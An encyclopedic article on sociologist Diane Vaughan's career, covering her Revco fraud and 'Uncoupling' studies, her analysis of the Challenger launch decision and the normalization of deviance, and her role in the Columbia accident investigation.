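# Diane Vaughan: career, books and public role of a sociologist of organizational failure

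## Education, university posts and the first two books

Diane Vaughan is an American sociologist who studies how organizations make mistakes, break rules and cause disasters. She is known for the idea of the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts departures from what it expected until they seem normal. She developed it in a 1996 book on why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, a flight that killed all seven people aboard. By then she had written two other books, one about a drugstore chain that cheated a welfare department and one about couples who split up, and much of her explanation of the Challenger launch draws on them.

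### Ohio State

Vaughan entered Ohio State University in the spring quarter of 1970, while raising children. That May, National Guard soldiers killed four students during a protest at Kent State University, also in Ohio, and Guard troops with gas masks soon faced students on her campus. In an interview for an American Sociological Association newsletter, she told Dustin Stoltz (2018) that tear gas came into the classroom while she took her first midterm, in history.

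Vaughan had no major, and the events of that spring drew her to a course on social change. Its teacher, Eva Sebo, was a Hungarian doctoral candidate from Columbia University writing her dissertation on Georg Simmel, one of the German founders of sociology. Sebo assigned four theorists: Peter Blau on power and exchange, Herbert Blumer on how people build meanings in dealing with one another, Lewis Coser on the uses of conflict, and Simmel himself. Students wrote four papers, each applying one of the theories to a reading from a book on social problems. Vaughan returned to her course notes when preparing for her graduate examinations. She told Stoltz that students apply theories to data in every class she teaches.

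After the 1971 uprising at Attica prison in New York State, Vaughan took a penology class that visited every prison in Ohio. She then worked for a summer at the Ohio Reformatory for Women and kept a diary. Her professor read it and told her to go to graduate school, which she had hardly considered. She received her bachelor's degree in 1973, her master's in 1974 and, in 1979, her doctorate under Simon Dinitz, a specialist in crime and deviance. *Curriculum vitae* (Vaughan, 2024) lists all the publications from her student years, which deal with halfway houses, early release from prison and customers defrauded by appliance repairmen.

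### Posts and fellowships

| Years | Post or fellowship |
|---|---|
| 1979–1982 | Postdoctoral fellow in the sociology of social control, Yale University |
| 1982–1984 | Research associate, Wellesley College Center for Research on Women |
| 1984–1986 | Assistant professor, Boston College |
| 1986–1996 | Associate professor, Boston College |
| 1986–1987 | Visiting fellow, Centre for Socio-Legal Studies, Wolfson College, Oxford |
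| 1988–1989 | Visiting fellow, American Bar Foundation, Chicago |
| 1996–2005 | Professor, Boston College |
| 1996–1997 | Fellow, Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton |
| 2003–2004 | Fellow, John Simon Guggenheim Memorial Foundation |
| From 2005 | Professor of Sociology and International and Public Affairs, Columbia University |

Vaughan was promoted twice at Boston College, in 1986, the year *Uncoupling* was published, and in 1996, the year her Challenger study was published. In January 2024 she still listed herself as a professor at Columbia University and was working on another book, about theorizing.

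### The Revco case

For her dissertation, Vaughan wanted to combine the study of organizations with the study of crime, two fields that rarely overlapped. Specialists in organizations did not study wrongdoing, while specialists in crime studied white-collar criminals, people of high status who broke the law in the course of their jobs. She wanted to study the organization itself as the offender. In *Analogy, Cases, and Comparative Social Organization*, a 2014 chapter on how she builds theories, Vaughan recalls that the local papers then reported a case of this kind.

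Revco Discount Drug Stores, a chain based in Twinsburg, Ohio, used a computer-generated double-billing scheme to take more than half a million dollars in Medicaid funds from the Ohio Department of Public Welfare. Medicaid is the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and both the state and the federal government lost money. But Vaughan (1983) reported in *Controlling Unlawful Organizational Behavior* that the company believed the money was rightfully its own, which does not fit a picture of plain theft.

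In the opening sentence of *Controlling Unlawful Organizational Behavior*, a pharmacist in an Ohio Revco store notices that a neighborhood podiatrist, the first suspect in the case, has been prescribing large quantities of narcotics and tranquilizers, which a foot doctor would seldom need. Revco itself had been billing the department falsely. It submitted its claims on computer tape, and the department ran a program that spot-checked the tapes for irregularities. The company had arranged the false entries so cleverly that the program missed them, and the fraud went on for a long time.

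To explain how false claims get through, Vaughan borrowed from the economist Michael Spence, who in 1974 described how firms hire from a large pool of applicants. Getting to know every applicant well costs too much, so employers rely on signals such as a degree, a letter of recommendation or a previous job. Vaughan concluded that people can fake these signals and that an employer who skips a thorough check will probably not notice. A welfare department with a mass of claims to process likewise relies on the signals on the tape and accepts claims that have the right ones.

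Large organizations cannot examine every exchange between them individually, so they rely on standard forms, intricate records and trust, and monitor only in a general way. In *Transaction Systems and Unlawful Organizational Behavior*, Vaughan (1982) argued that these arrangements, though meant for honest business, also make dishonest business fairly safe, and that opportunities for it increase as the system grows more complex. She called some of these systems criminogenic, meaning that they repeatedly generate violations. Her example was Medicaid, which had burdensome paperwork, poor quality control and weak verification of data.

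A complex system can also give a claimant a motive to go around the rules, either because two organizations' procedures are incompatible or because the system blocks the claimant from money it could legitimately collect. This could explain Revco's belief that it was only taking what it was owed, though a company that has been caught might be expected to say that anyway.

### From Merton to a theory of organizations

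The dissertation treated competition, the features of organizations and regulation in three separate chapters. Vaughan later judged that these chapters described the problem without explaining it. While revising them for publication, she noticed that she had called organizational features "legitimate means" to accomplish deviance. The phrase comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. He argued in 1938 that society holds up economic success as a goal for everyone but limits access to the education and jobs needed to reach it, so some people who are blocked turn to crime. Merton was explaining rates of individual crime, and Vaughan saw that she could apply his argument to organizations.

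Vaughan changed Merton's theory by applying it to organizations. Merton had concentrated on people without access to legitimate means. Vaughan argued that the pressure toward deviance also reaches the middle and upper classes, since a student with every advantage still competes for a place in graduate school and a manager still has to meet the quarter's profit goal. Organizations likewise compete for money, qualified employees, sales territory, market share, members or parishioners. Those at the top compete to stay there, and those at the bottom compete to avoid failing. On this view, the authorities catch and punish marginal firms more often because those firms lack resources, not because they commit more than their share of the misconduct.

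Her finished explanation has three parts. Competition for scarce resources and unclear norms about what business may do put pressure on an organization to reach its goals unlawfully. The organization's structure provides the opportunity. Ranks, specialized units and scattered offices create many places where misconduct can occur and hide each one from the others. Vaughan called this effect structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's divisions, rules and paperwork keep people from seeing what others know, without anyone intending to hide it. In the Revco study she stressed how it conceals people who break rules on the organization's behalf.

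Regulation, the last of the three parts, affects whether anyone uses the opportunity. Regulators have a limited view of a company from outside, and they are also limited in how they can act because they and the company depend on each other. This makes penalties much less effective, so an employee considering a violation has less to fear. Vaughan argued that misconduct requires all three parts together, and she therefore described it as the product of an organizational system.

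Vaughan had made the general point to lawyers a year before the book, in *Toward Understanding Unlawful Organizational Behavior* (1982). She argued that a regulatory agency's record of trials, convictions and penalties is not enough on its own to judge the agency by, because the social structure keeps generating the violations the agency is meant to stop.

In her book on corporate crime, Vaughan concluded that less regulation and a more sensitive bureaucracy could reduce misconduct, and that the regulatory system may harm a corporation as much as the corporation harms others. The article on transaction systems largely reconciles this conclusion with her theory that weak control encourages violations. If complex transactions create both opportunities to cheat and grievances that motivate cheating, then simpler ones leave fewer opportunities, make cheating easier to detect and remove one of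 the reasons for it. The argument is persuasive for a billing system like Medicaid's, but less so for a factory that dumps waste at night, because what the factory gains does not depend on complex paperwork.

Vaughan knew that the book had little evidence about how the individuals involved had made their decisions. Most writers on white-collar crime explained such decisions by assuming an "amoral calculator", a manager who knowingly breaks rules because the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Revco and many other cases seemed to fit this description, but nobody had seriously tested it against the alternatives.

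*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) later reviewed the evidence on whether organizational misconduct is calculated. Evidence that it is included Gilbert Geis's study of price-fixing in the heavy electrical equipment industry, in which executives admitted they had known it was illegal, and documents in which Ford compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto with a monetary value for the lives that accidents would take. But Peter Grabosky's analysis of seventeen cases of misconduct in public bodies found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Vaughan also noted, citing her 1983 book among others, that the division of labor can leave employees unaware that they are contributing to an offense, because each does something legitimate and only their combined acts break the law.

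### *Uncoupling*

While teaching a large undergraduate criminology course, Vaughan explained corporate crime by writing her theory on the chalkboard as a list of concepts under three headings. When she moved on to police misconduct, which she had always taught as a separate subject, she saw that the list fitted it too. In the next class she tried it on domestic violence, and it worked again. She began to plan a book on the three subjects, with a fourth case in which the offender would be a large nonprofit organization, though such a case was hard to find in 1983.

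While she looked, Vaughan worked on a project about failing relationships. The subject was not entirely new to her, since she lists an article called "Uncoupling" from 1979, the year of her doctorate. She has warned that her retrospective account makes a meandering process look linear.

Vaughan published *Uncoupling: Turning Points in Intimate Relationships* in 1986. She started from an essay by Peter Berger and Hansfried Kellner on how two people become a couple. The partners set up house, begin to have "our friends" as well as "my friends" and "your friends", and replace habits that confirmed their separate identities with habits that confirm their partnership. Vaughan supposed that breaking up would be the same process in reverse. She gathered chronological accounts from gay and straight people who had been married or had lived together, and found that breaking up was a gradual transition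 with recognizable stages.

Both partners go through the same transition, but they start and finish at different times. One of them, whom Vaughan calls the initiator, becomes unhappy and begins to leave, socially and psychologically, while the relationship outwardly continues. The initiator's signals of discontent are weak at first and later become stronger and more frequent, but the partner does not take them as a sign of serious trouble. By the time the partner gets a signal that is impossible to miss or deny, the initiator is ready to leave and the relationship is difficult to save. When they physically separate, the initiator is prepared, but the partner is not and only then begins the stages that the initiator went through long before.

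Vaughan argues that two people who live together can drift far apart without one of them noticing, partly because of the order in which information arrives. Each warning comes singly, among ordinary days when all seems well. A complaint followed by an affectionate weekend is a mixed signal, and a complaint repeated every week becomes routine.

The partner's existing beliefs explain the rest. The couple's habits and rituals represent stability and tend to hide change. Underlying them are the wider society's beliefs about how long relationships last and what they are normally like. "Ours wouldn't be normal if we didn't," one partner said of having trouble, and another assumed that all couples lose interest in sex after a while. People who think this way notice the signs but treat them as the ordinary troubles of living with someone.

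The evidence has a weakness that is hard to avoid, because people who describe a breakup know how it ended. An initiator may find early signals in a quarrel that meant little at the time. The partner's reasons for not worrying are less open to that doubt, since people influenced by hindsight would tend to say they had seen the breakup coming. The book reached readers well beyond sociology departments, and between 1988 and 1993 publishers in Hamburg, Stockholm, Milan, São Paulo, Buenos Aires and Tokyo brought out their own editions.

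### Analogical theorizing

Vaughan saw the couples as a case of organizational failure, since an intimate relationship is, in her phrase, among "the smallest organizations we create". She had not regarded them as a case of misconduct and did not apply her 1983 framework to them. She then saw parallels with Revco. In both cases, trouble built up over a long period, information departed from expectations a little at a time, and people missed or ignored early warnings.

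Vaughan developed such parallels into a method she named analogical theorizing, which builds theory by comparing similar events in organizations or groups that differ in size, complexity and purpose. She compares a corporation with a couple, for example, whereas sociologists ordinarily compare cases of the same kind, such as two revolutions.

Vaughan bases this approach on the work of Simmel, whom she had first read in Sebo's course. Simmel held that sociology's central task is to separate the form of a social phenomenon from its content. A scholar can therefore compare domestic violence, gang fights and wars between states to identify the features of violence itself. Vaughan adds that all organizations, large or small, share basic features, such as hierarchy, a division of labor, goals and standards of conduct, and basic processes, such as competition, conflict and the exercise of power.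 These similarities make it possible to compare a drugstore chain with a marriage.

The researcher picks a case because it looks like an example of something, such as organizational failure, and treats that guess as a hypothesis. The researcher uses the main concepts of an existing theory to sort the material loosely, then works out the pattern of the case itself before comparing it with the theory and with earlier cases. Similarities confirm what the researcher suspected, but differences matter more because they force a correction to the theory or show that the case was never an example of what it seemed to be. The result becomes the hypothesis for the next case, which should come from a different kind of organization.

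Revco falsified its signals so that the department would not notice, whereas the initiators in the couples often believed that their signals were strong and direct, and their partners still missed them. Deception therefore cannot be a necessary part of the explanation. From the Revco material, Vaughan could see that a check had failed, but she could learn little about how anyone at the department had understood the claims. The couples could tell her what the signs had meant to the person who received them, so she could add interpretation to a theory that had dealt mainly with structure. She also learned from them that a very small organization can produce mistakes systematically without anyone breaking a rule.

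Other sociologists had worked in a similar way without naming it. Erving Goffman developed his idea of the "total institution" in a mental hospital and extended it to prisons, monasteries and naval vessels. Blau, another author on Sebo's reading list, began with love between two people, then moved on to groups and complex organizations. Jack Goldstone and Bert Useem took five principles from the study of revolutions and tested them on thirteen prison riots. Vaughan's contribution was to write the procedure down so that others could learn it, in answer to a graduate student who complained that sociologists learn theories but never learn how people theorize.

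A researcher who looks for similarities between cases risks seeing ones that aren't there. Vaughan's defense is that everyone starts with theories in mind, and that it is safer to state them and then look for evidence against them than to pretend to have none. Her study of couples offers her some support, because she did not expect them to resemble Revco. But she interpreted both cases using Spence's idea of signals, which may explain some of the resemblance.

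Both cases also ended badly, and studying failures alone cannot show whether successful organizations miss just as many warnings. Vaughan did not take up that problem until her study of air traffic control, which she chose as a negative case, one where the outcome under study mostly does not occur. She first turned to a large nonprofit, which she had been looking for since 1983 and believed she had found in January 1986, when NASA lost Challenger.

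## The Challenger study and the normalization of deviance

Challenger lifted off from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida on the morning of January 28, 1986, and broke apart 73 seconds later. The air temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Two solid-fuel rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, made them in Utah in segments, which crews joined in Florida. Two O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. An O-ring is a ring of rubber-like material that sits in a groove and blocks a leak when pressure pushes it into the gap. The material stiffens in the cold. The shuttle's rings were nearly 38 feet around and 0.28 inches thick, according to Ronald Bracewell, a Stanford electrical engineer who reviewed Vaughan's book for Times Higher Education in *Spacemen behaving badly* (1996).

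President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, a former attorney general. It concluded that the seals had failed in the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster, letting hot gas escape. It also blamed flawed decision making. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had objected to flying in the cold, and NASA managers had gone ahead without telling their superiors about the dispute. NASA was short of money and under pressure to fly often, so the press and the public concluded that its managers had knowingly risked seven lives.

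### From misconduct to mistake

In December 1985, the organizers of a panel on secrecy in organizations asked Vaughan for a paper for the following summer (Davies, 1996, *Risk in the rules*). She was still considering a topic when Challenger was lost, and she expected the case to be a short project. NASA seemed to be the large nonprofit offender she had been looking for. It seemed to have what she later described to Columbia Magazine as "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind" (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*).

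Vaughan would count the launch as misconduct if managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls choosing the three most controversial violations in the commission's report and comparing them with NASA's written procedures. In the thirteenth month of the project, during her fellowship year at Oxford, she discovered that the managers had followed the procedures in all three cases, and she abandoned her hypothesis.

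After serious O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, for example, NASA managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. The booster project manager then waived it before each of the year's remaining flights, although nobody had fixed the problem. Commission members were angry because they took a constraint to be an order not to fly and "waive" to mean "ignore." At NASA, however, a constraint required an extra review before launch, and a waiver was a signed document recording that the review had taken place and that engineering analysis supported an exception.

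The phrase "acceptable risk" caused a similar misunderstanding. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find it on the booster charts and accused NASA of playing Russian roulette. The commission had looked only at charts for the boosters. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other shuttle parts, and in the National Archives she found a 1981 NASA document that explained it. Before each launch, engineers had to decide whether to accept the risk that remained after they had done everything possible to make a part safe. The phrase meant that they had completed this procedure. The paperwork weakens the case for deliberate wrongdoing, since the managers had put their decisions on record, but it does not show that their judgment was sound.

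Vaughan blames the commission's errors on haste and hindsight. It had three months, relied on briefings from staff investigators and searched its huge database by keyword, which took documents out of context. Of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch, the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching.

Vaughan had years to study the case, and she used more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 staff interviews, most of them with people who never testified in public. She put off interviewing the five key NASA managers until 1992, when she knew enough to ask them questions that the commission had not. She calls the result a historical ethnography, a reconstruction from documents and interviews of how people in a past setting understood what they were doing.

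Some of Vaughan's corrections are weaker than others. She faults the Presidential Commission for reporting that Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, had called the joint's design "unacceptable" in a 1977 memo, when he had written that making "no change" to it was unacceptable. But the commission's chapter on the joint's history described the memo just as she does. The commission also quoted a 1979 memo, drafted by Ray and signed by his branch chief, that called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable." Ray later joined the team that modified the joint, and Vaughan reports that he came to regard it as an acceptable risk, but his early objections were stronger than her example suggests.

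The University of Chicago Press published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in January 1996, ten years after the accident. Vaughan devoted the first chapter to making the strongest case she could that the managers were "amoral calculators", and then rebutted it. A social scientist who reviewed the book in *The Launch of STS-51L* admired the analysis but wished Vaughan had abandoned that case sooner.

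### How the engineers came to accept the damage

Vaughan explains the normalization of deviance at NASA in three parts. The first is a belief that developed among the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters.

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings, so any burn was a departure from the design. But the shuttle was a new kind of vehicle, built to be repaired and flown again, and the work group expected every flight to come back with some damage. Most flights had no O-ring damage. When it did occur, the engineers usually found a local cause and fixed it, and the next flights had none. The engineers received warnings one at a time, with reassuring intervals in between, as the partners in *Uncoupling* did.

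Vaughan found the same five steps repeated through the records: a signal of danger appeared, the work group officially acknowledged the added risk, reviewed the evidence, and accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew.

The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, produced the first such signal from a mission. Inspectors found that gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring in the right booster, nearly a fifth of its thickness. This was the worst damage ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint on a recovered booster. Thiokol attributed it to holes in the putty that shielded the ring from the heat, a problem that seemed limited and fixable. NASA accepted the risk and flew the third mission in March 1982, a few months before Thiokol began testing better ways to apply the putty.

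The official acknowledgement is the weakest step in this example. The commission found that the damage did not come up at the top-level review before the third flight. The Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in Alabama that managed the boosters, also did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, although it entered other anomalies there. This is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's statement that the group unfailingly followed the rules, though it fits her account of how little information reached the top.

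The first decision to accept O-ring erosion set a numerical standard, and each safe return made that decision a precedent. In December 1982 Marshall stopped classifying the second O-ring as a dependable backup, because tests had shown that the joint could flex open and leave the ring unable to seal. Flights continued, and engineers still trusted the backup. Vaughan calls these decisions as a whole an "incremental descent into poor judgment."

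Vaughan found that engineers and managers had made these decisions together, though she had expected to find managers overruling engineers' warnings. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared the charts used to justify the earlier flights.

### The culture of production and structural secrecy

The second part of the explanation, the culture of production, is the set of beliefs about schedules, cost and engineering practice that made these choices seem ordinary. Vaughan traces it to three demands on the work group. The Apollo program of the 1960s had left NASA with a commitment to rigorous, quantitative engineering. In the 1970s, the agency promised a reluctant Congress a shuttle that would fly often and largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites, so cost and schedule became part of the engineers' job. NASA also handed more work to contractors, and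 coordinating them required extensive rules and paperwork.

Each demand helped to keep the shuttle flying. The group used measurements taken after each flight to conclude that the joint was acceptable, though it did not fully understand why the joint behaved as it did. Concern about the schedule discouraged it from stopping flights for long tests. Because its members had followed every procedure, they were sure their answer was right. Their training had also taught them to expect compromises between cost and safety.

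A booster manager at Marshall told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, but eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences." The budget had affected which problem seemed urgent, though he did not describe a decision to trade safety for money.

The third part, structural secrecy, explains why nobody outside the work group stepped in. In the Revco study, Vaughan had stressed how structural secrecy conceals rule-breakers. At NASA, she found that nobody was hiding the erosion and that officials well above the work group knew about it, but these officials did not get a full picture of the doubts.

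Before each launch, NASA held a four-level Flight Readiness Review, in which outsiders tried to find flaws in the engineers' analysis. At the lowest level, the engineers brought thick packets of charts and argued for a day. By the top level, the material had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, and the ambiguities and contradictory data were gone. Outside safety panels inspected only occasionally and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious. Reviewers could challenge what the work group presented but had little means of discovering what it had overlooked.

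### The eve of the launch

Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a teleconference on January 27, 1986, about the cold forecast for the next morning. Engineers at the contractor, Thiokol, recommended against launching below 53°F, the O-ring temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch.

The engineers had prepared in a hurry because they wanted a decision before midnight, when costly preparations would begin at the launch site. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA managers found errors, and some of the data contradicted the engineers' argument. The case was poor by the standards of the agency's reviews, and the managers attacked it more harshly than usual.

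After the accident, many of the engineers said that they hadn't had the data to convince NASA, but they did have it. Two investigators on the commission's staff, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with O-ring damage for every launch and found a clear relationship. The Presidential Commission printed one graph of the flights with damage and a second that added the flights without it. Nobody in the work group had thought to draw the second graph, which is the important one because damaged flights alone cannot show how often cold or warm launches had no damage.

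Thiokol's representatives then left the line to talk privately. Its managers overruled their engineers, and the company returned to the call recommending launch. There was no video link, so nobody in Alabama or Florida knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at the other two sites expected the launch to be called off. All but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage but no catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe had said nothing on the line because he followed NASA's norms about who could speak in such discussions.

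They also did not know how cold the joint would get. The U.S. House of Representatives reported after its own inquiry that Thiokol later calculated the failed joint had been at 16°F, far colder than the air, partly because the liquid hydrogen in the shuttle's fuel tank had drawn heat from it overnight.

Vaughan assembled all the material on the teleconference only when she wrote the last part of the book. She then saw that the three causes she had found in the earlier decisions had also operated that night. The participants judged the cold against an established belief that the joint was safe, they demanded the usual kind of proof, and distance concealed their disagreements. She concluded that conformity had caused the disaster.

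### Objections and replies

The book can seem to excuse the managers if nobody broke a rule. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found Vaughan's argument that the managers were not amoral calculators mostly persuasive. But he complained that she too often relied on people having followed procedure, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven." People can follow procedures and still know they are doing wrong. He also thought she had limited access to events at Thiokol, whose engineers may have been more worried before the launch than her account suggests.

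A Thiokol memo of August 22, 1985, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, partly supports both of them. Five months before the accident, Arnold Thompson, who supervised structural design, wrote that the O-ring problem "has lately become acute." But he recommended slightly thicker O-rings and larger shims to tighten the joint in the near term, and did not ask NASA to stop flying.

In her 1998 article on rational choice, Vaughan accepts that punishment is appropriate and that "people must be held responsible for action resulting in social harm," but she argues that it does not go far enough. Whoever replaces a dismissed manager inherits the same goals, budget and schedule, and the threat of a penalty cannot deter people who believe they are acting properly. She would have regulators visit more often and require top administrators to match their goals to their resources. This is a good answer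 to the charge that she excuses managers, but it does not settle Meiksins's question of what people at Thiokol knew.

Vaughan also uses the case to reinterpret deliberate offenses. She points out that the executives in Geis's price-fixing study knew the law but were following the customs of their industry and did not see themselves as deviant. She suggests that deviance had become normal for them too. The comparison is plausible, but it stretches the concept. NASA's engineers misjudged a danger, whereas the executives knowingly broke the law, so a threat of prison might well have influenced them.

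Another objection is that Vaughan explains the decision by culture rather than power. Meiksins noted that Thiokol apparently voiced its concerns only after NASA, its customer, asked for them, and that NASA responded aggressively, so the hierarchy between the two organizations may have affected the decision. In the 1998 article, Vaughan argues that power lay higher up. Congress, the White House and NASA's leaders had made routine, economical spaceflight a priority, expanded contracting and allowed civilians to fly, and the story of scheming managers hid their part in the disaster. That is a serious argument about power, but it concerns decisions made years earlier. She does report that NASA's managers intimidated Thiokol's people on the call, and she attributes their harshness to the importance of the schedule, but a contractor can give way to an important customer without sharing its beliefs.

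Before publication, Vaughan sent the manuscript to the NASA and Thiokol people she had interviewed. Most offered only minor factual corrections and told her that it helped them understand what they had done. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had argued hardest against the launch and had helped her with the technology for years, was the exception. He told her, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' agreement is modest evidence for her account, since it was kinder to most of them than the commission's.

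Her theory of situated action contains a reply to him, which is that people do make reasoned choices, but their surroundings limit the options they notice and influence which ones seem rational. This helps explain why the engineers never drew the graph that could have stopped the launch. It explains Boisjoly's own case less well, because he saw the right option and argued for it, but his managers overruled him.

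Bracewell, in Times Higher Education, objected as an engineer. He agreed that the launch was a mistake in view of the outcome, but could not see what the participants should have done to avoid the charge. Engineers have always learned from collapsed bridges and crashed aircraft, and they cannot guard against a failure they do not yet understand. Vaughan partly answers this objection in her 1998 article. She argues that NASA was right to demand rigorous numbers from people who wanted to launch, but should have accepted experts' observations and intuition when they wanted to stop a launch in conditions nobody had met before. Everyone on the call could also have worked through the data together instead of cross-examining the people who presented it. She acknowledges that this is easier to see in hindsight. Still, the first suggestion is a usable rule, because it requires less proof for stopping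 a launch, which causes only a delay.

### Honors

The book won the 1996 Robert K. Merton Book Award from the American Sociological Association's section on science, knowledge and technology. Vaughan had built her first theory on Merton's. In 1997 the book received the Alpha Sigma Nu National Book Award from the Association of Jesuit Colleges and Universities and an honorable mention for the American Sociological Association's Distinguished Scholarly Publication Award.

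The book also won the Rachel Carson Prize, which the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) gives for a book in its field that makes an important contribution to public debate or social change. Vaughan dates the award to 1997, but a published list of winners has it under 1998.

Her curriculum vitae also lists 1996 "nominations" for the Pulitzer Prize and the National Book Award. She uses "finalist" for two other prizes, so these nominations probably mean only that her publisher entered the book, as publishers do with many titles for both awards.

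## The shuttle Columbia accident and Vaughan's public role

The press covered *The Challenger Launch Decision* widely when it appeared, mostly as a criticism of NASA. NASA did not contact Vaughan, but groups that did dangerous work of their own invited her to speak. Her curriculum vitae lists a keynote address in April 1996 to the Forest Service's "hotshots and smokejumpers", elite wildfire crews, and another that October to a conference on errors in health care. In June she spoke to a national meeting of investigative reporters about how an organization's culture gets in the way of their work. Business schools were already using "Carter Racing", a teaching case that recreates the Challenger decision and draws on the conference paper that began her project.

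### The foam strike and the telephone

The shuttle Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of foam insulation broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour, breaching its heat protection. Launch-site cameras recorded the strike, and worried engineers asked for detailed pictures from Defense Department satellites. NASA's managers turned them down because they had decided, without adequate data, that the damage would require only some tile repairs after landing. On February 1, as the shuttle reentered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the wing and melted its aluminum structure. The shuttle broke up over Texas, and all seven people aboard died.

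Vaughan, then at Boston College, began receiving calls within about an hour and a half of the accident. She told Salon that day, in an interview titled *First find out what happened — then find out why*, that tight budgets were the one thing she knew the Challenger and Columbia accidents had in common. She had heard about the foam but thought it far too early to settle on a cause.

Within days of the accident, shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore showed reporters a piece of foam and discounted it as the probable cause. He explained that foam had hit shuttles on earlier launches and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan was astonished, because engineers had become comfortable with burned O-rings in much the same way before the Challenger accident. She received an e-mail headed "Déjà Vu All Over Again!" from a former NASA booster manager who had played a major part in the Challenger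 launch.

Vaughan later wrote an account of that year for the American Journal of Sociology, *NASA Revisited* (2006). She based it on more than 1,200 e-mails, cards recording each telephone contact, press reports, and successive drafts of the chapters on the accident's social causes. For the first three weeks she spent twelve hours a day answering reporters and the public, and she put aside her field research on air traffic control. Her correspondents included NASA engineers, accident investigators, lawyers looking for an expert witness, and a whistleblower. Nobody contradicted her, but she doesn't take this as proof that she was right, because the people who wrote saw her as a critic of NASA and tended to be critics themselves.

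### Testimony in Houston

NASA activated the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), which grew to thirteen members under Harold Gehman, a retired admiral. Vaughan was first a witness, then an outside consultant, and finally a paid researcher on the staff. Some accounts imply that she was a member of the board, but she never was. Columbia Magazine, for example, wrote in its winter 2025–26 issue that the board had asked her to "sit on" it.

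Vaughan arrived in Houston on April 22 expecting a hostile examination. Instead, staff members asked her to sign their copies of her book. Gehman had read it two weeks after the accident and had been recommending it to his colleagues since. The board members studying NASA's decisions about foam asked her to interpret their evidence. One of them was Sally Ride, a former astronaut who had also served on the Challenger commission.

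At the public hearing the next day, Vaughan showed a chart called "The Trickle-Down Effect". It traced how budget and policy decisions in Washington had changed NASA's structure and culture, and how those changes had affected engineers' decisions about risk. She hoped reporters would pick up the title. Near the end, a board member, John Logsdon, asked whether NASA had ever consulted her about the book. She answered that even her high school boyfriend had called, "but NASA never called." The room laughed, and the press used that line instead. NASA's chief flight director wrote to her that it was "a very cheap shot." Sean O'Keefe, the head of the agency, remarked, "Book sales must be up." An associate administrator at NASA then called her and spent two hours denying any similarity between the accidents.

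### "History as Cause"

In June the board moved to the Washington area to write its report and asked Vaughan to comment on drafts. The outline ranked the organizational causes in order of importance. She argued that readers would not understand the ranking and that the causes had worked together. Gehman accepted her revised outline but objected to one part, telling her, "History is a scene setter, not a cause." She offered to write a trial chapter linking political decisions to NASA's organization and then to its treatment of the foam. The board could use or discard it. Gehman accepted the draft as soon as she sent it in July, and it became Chapter 8, "History as Cause: Columbia and Challenger".

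The board spent four hours going through the chapter line by line. Vaughan cut it from 25 single-spaced pages to 18 and toned down a style that members found "bombastic and poetic." The board also removed a sentence that named three middle-level managers and said that responsibility reached higher than them. She reports that none of her original points was lost, and the published chapter does tell the White House and Congress to accept responsibility for the effects of their decisions.

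Chapter 7, on NASA's organization, had more problems. Several people had written separate sections, and the board found the chapter as a whole unclear. Vaughan had to leave for a sociology conference eleven days before the printing deadline. Another member took over the rewriting, and the rewritten version left out the causal link she had wanted between the organization's problems and its weak safety system.

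The report appeared on August 26, 2003, and gave the organizational causes as much weight as the foam. In 1986 the Presidential Commission had treated flawed decision making only as a contributing cause. Vaughan found that the people writing the new report did not want to single out individuals. When NASA demoted Linda Ham, who had headed the mission management team and turned down the engineers' request for pictures, one of the report's writers called her "just the person who happened to be standing there at the time." They believed any other manager in her post would have done the same, a strong claim that cannot be checked.

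When Vaughan joined the staff, she signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the board owned what she wrote. She kept talking to reporters as an independent scholar without telling them about her new job, and used her cell phone to hide where she was. She calls this deception and says it felt like a violation of trust. Readers of those interviews would have taken her for an outsider who happened to agree with the board. Gehman allowed the interviews as long as she revealed nothing confidential and did not appear to speak for the board. Others there encouraged her because she could speak publicly when they could not. She also admits that, having "hung up my hat as a critical sociologist at the CAIB door," she could no longer criticize the report.

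### How alike the accidents were

Vaughan compared the Challenger and Columbia accidents in "Changing NASA", her chapter in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, edited by Dick and Launius (2006). NASA had gradually come to accept foam strikes, which the design did not permit, just as it had come to accept O-ring erosion. In both cases, NASA had cut its safety staff, managers responsible for both safety and schedule were thinking about later flights, and engineers who raised a concern had to prove that the flight was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

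She also found differences between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. NASA had expected since the design stage to replace damaged heat tiles, so it classed foam damage as a maintenance problem from the first flight. O-ring erosion had prompted a series of worried memos before 1986, but the foam had not. Managers in 2003 had sixteen days to think, whereas the Challenger teleconference lasted a few hours.

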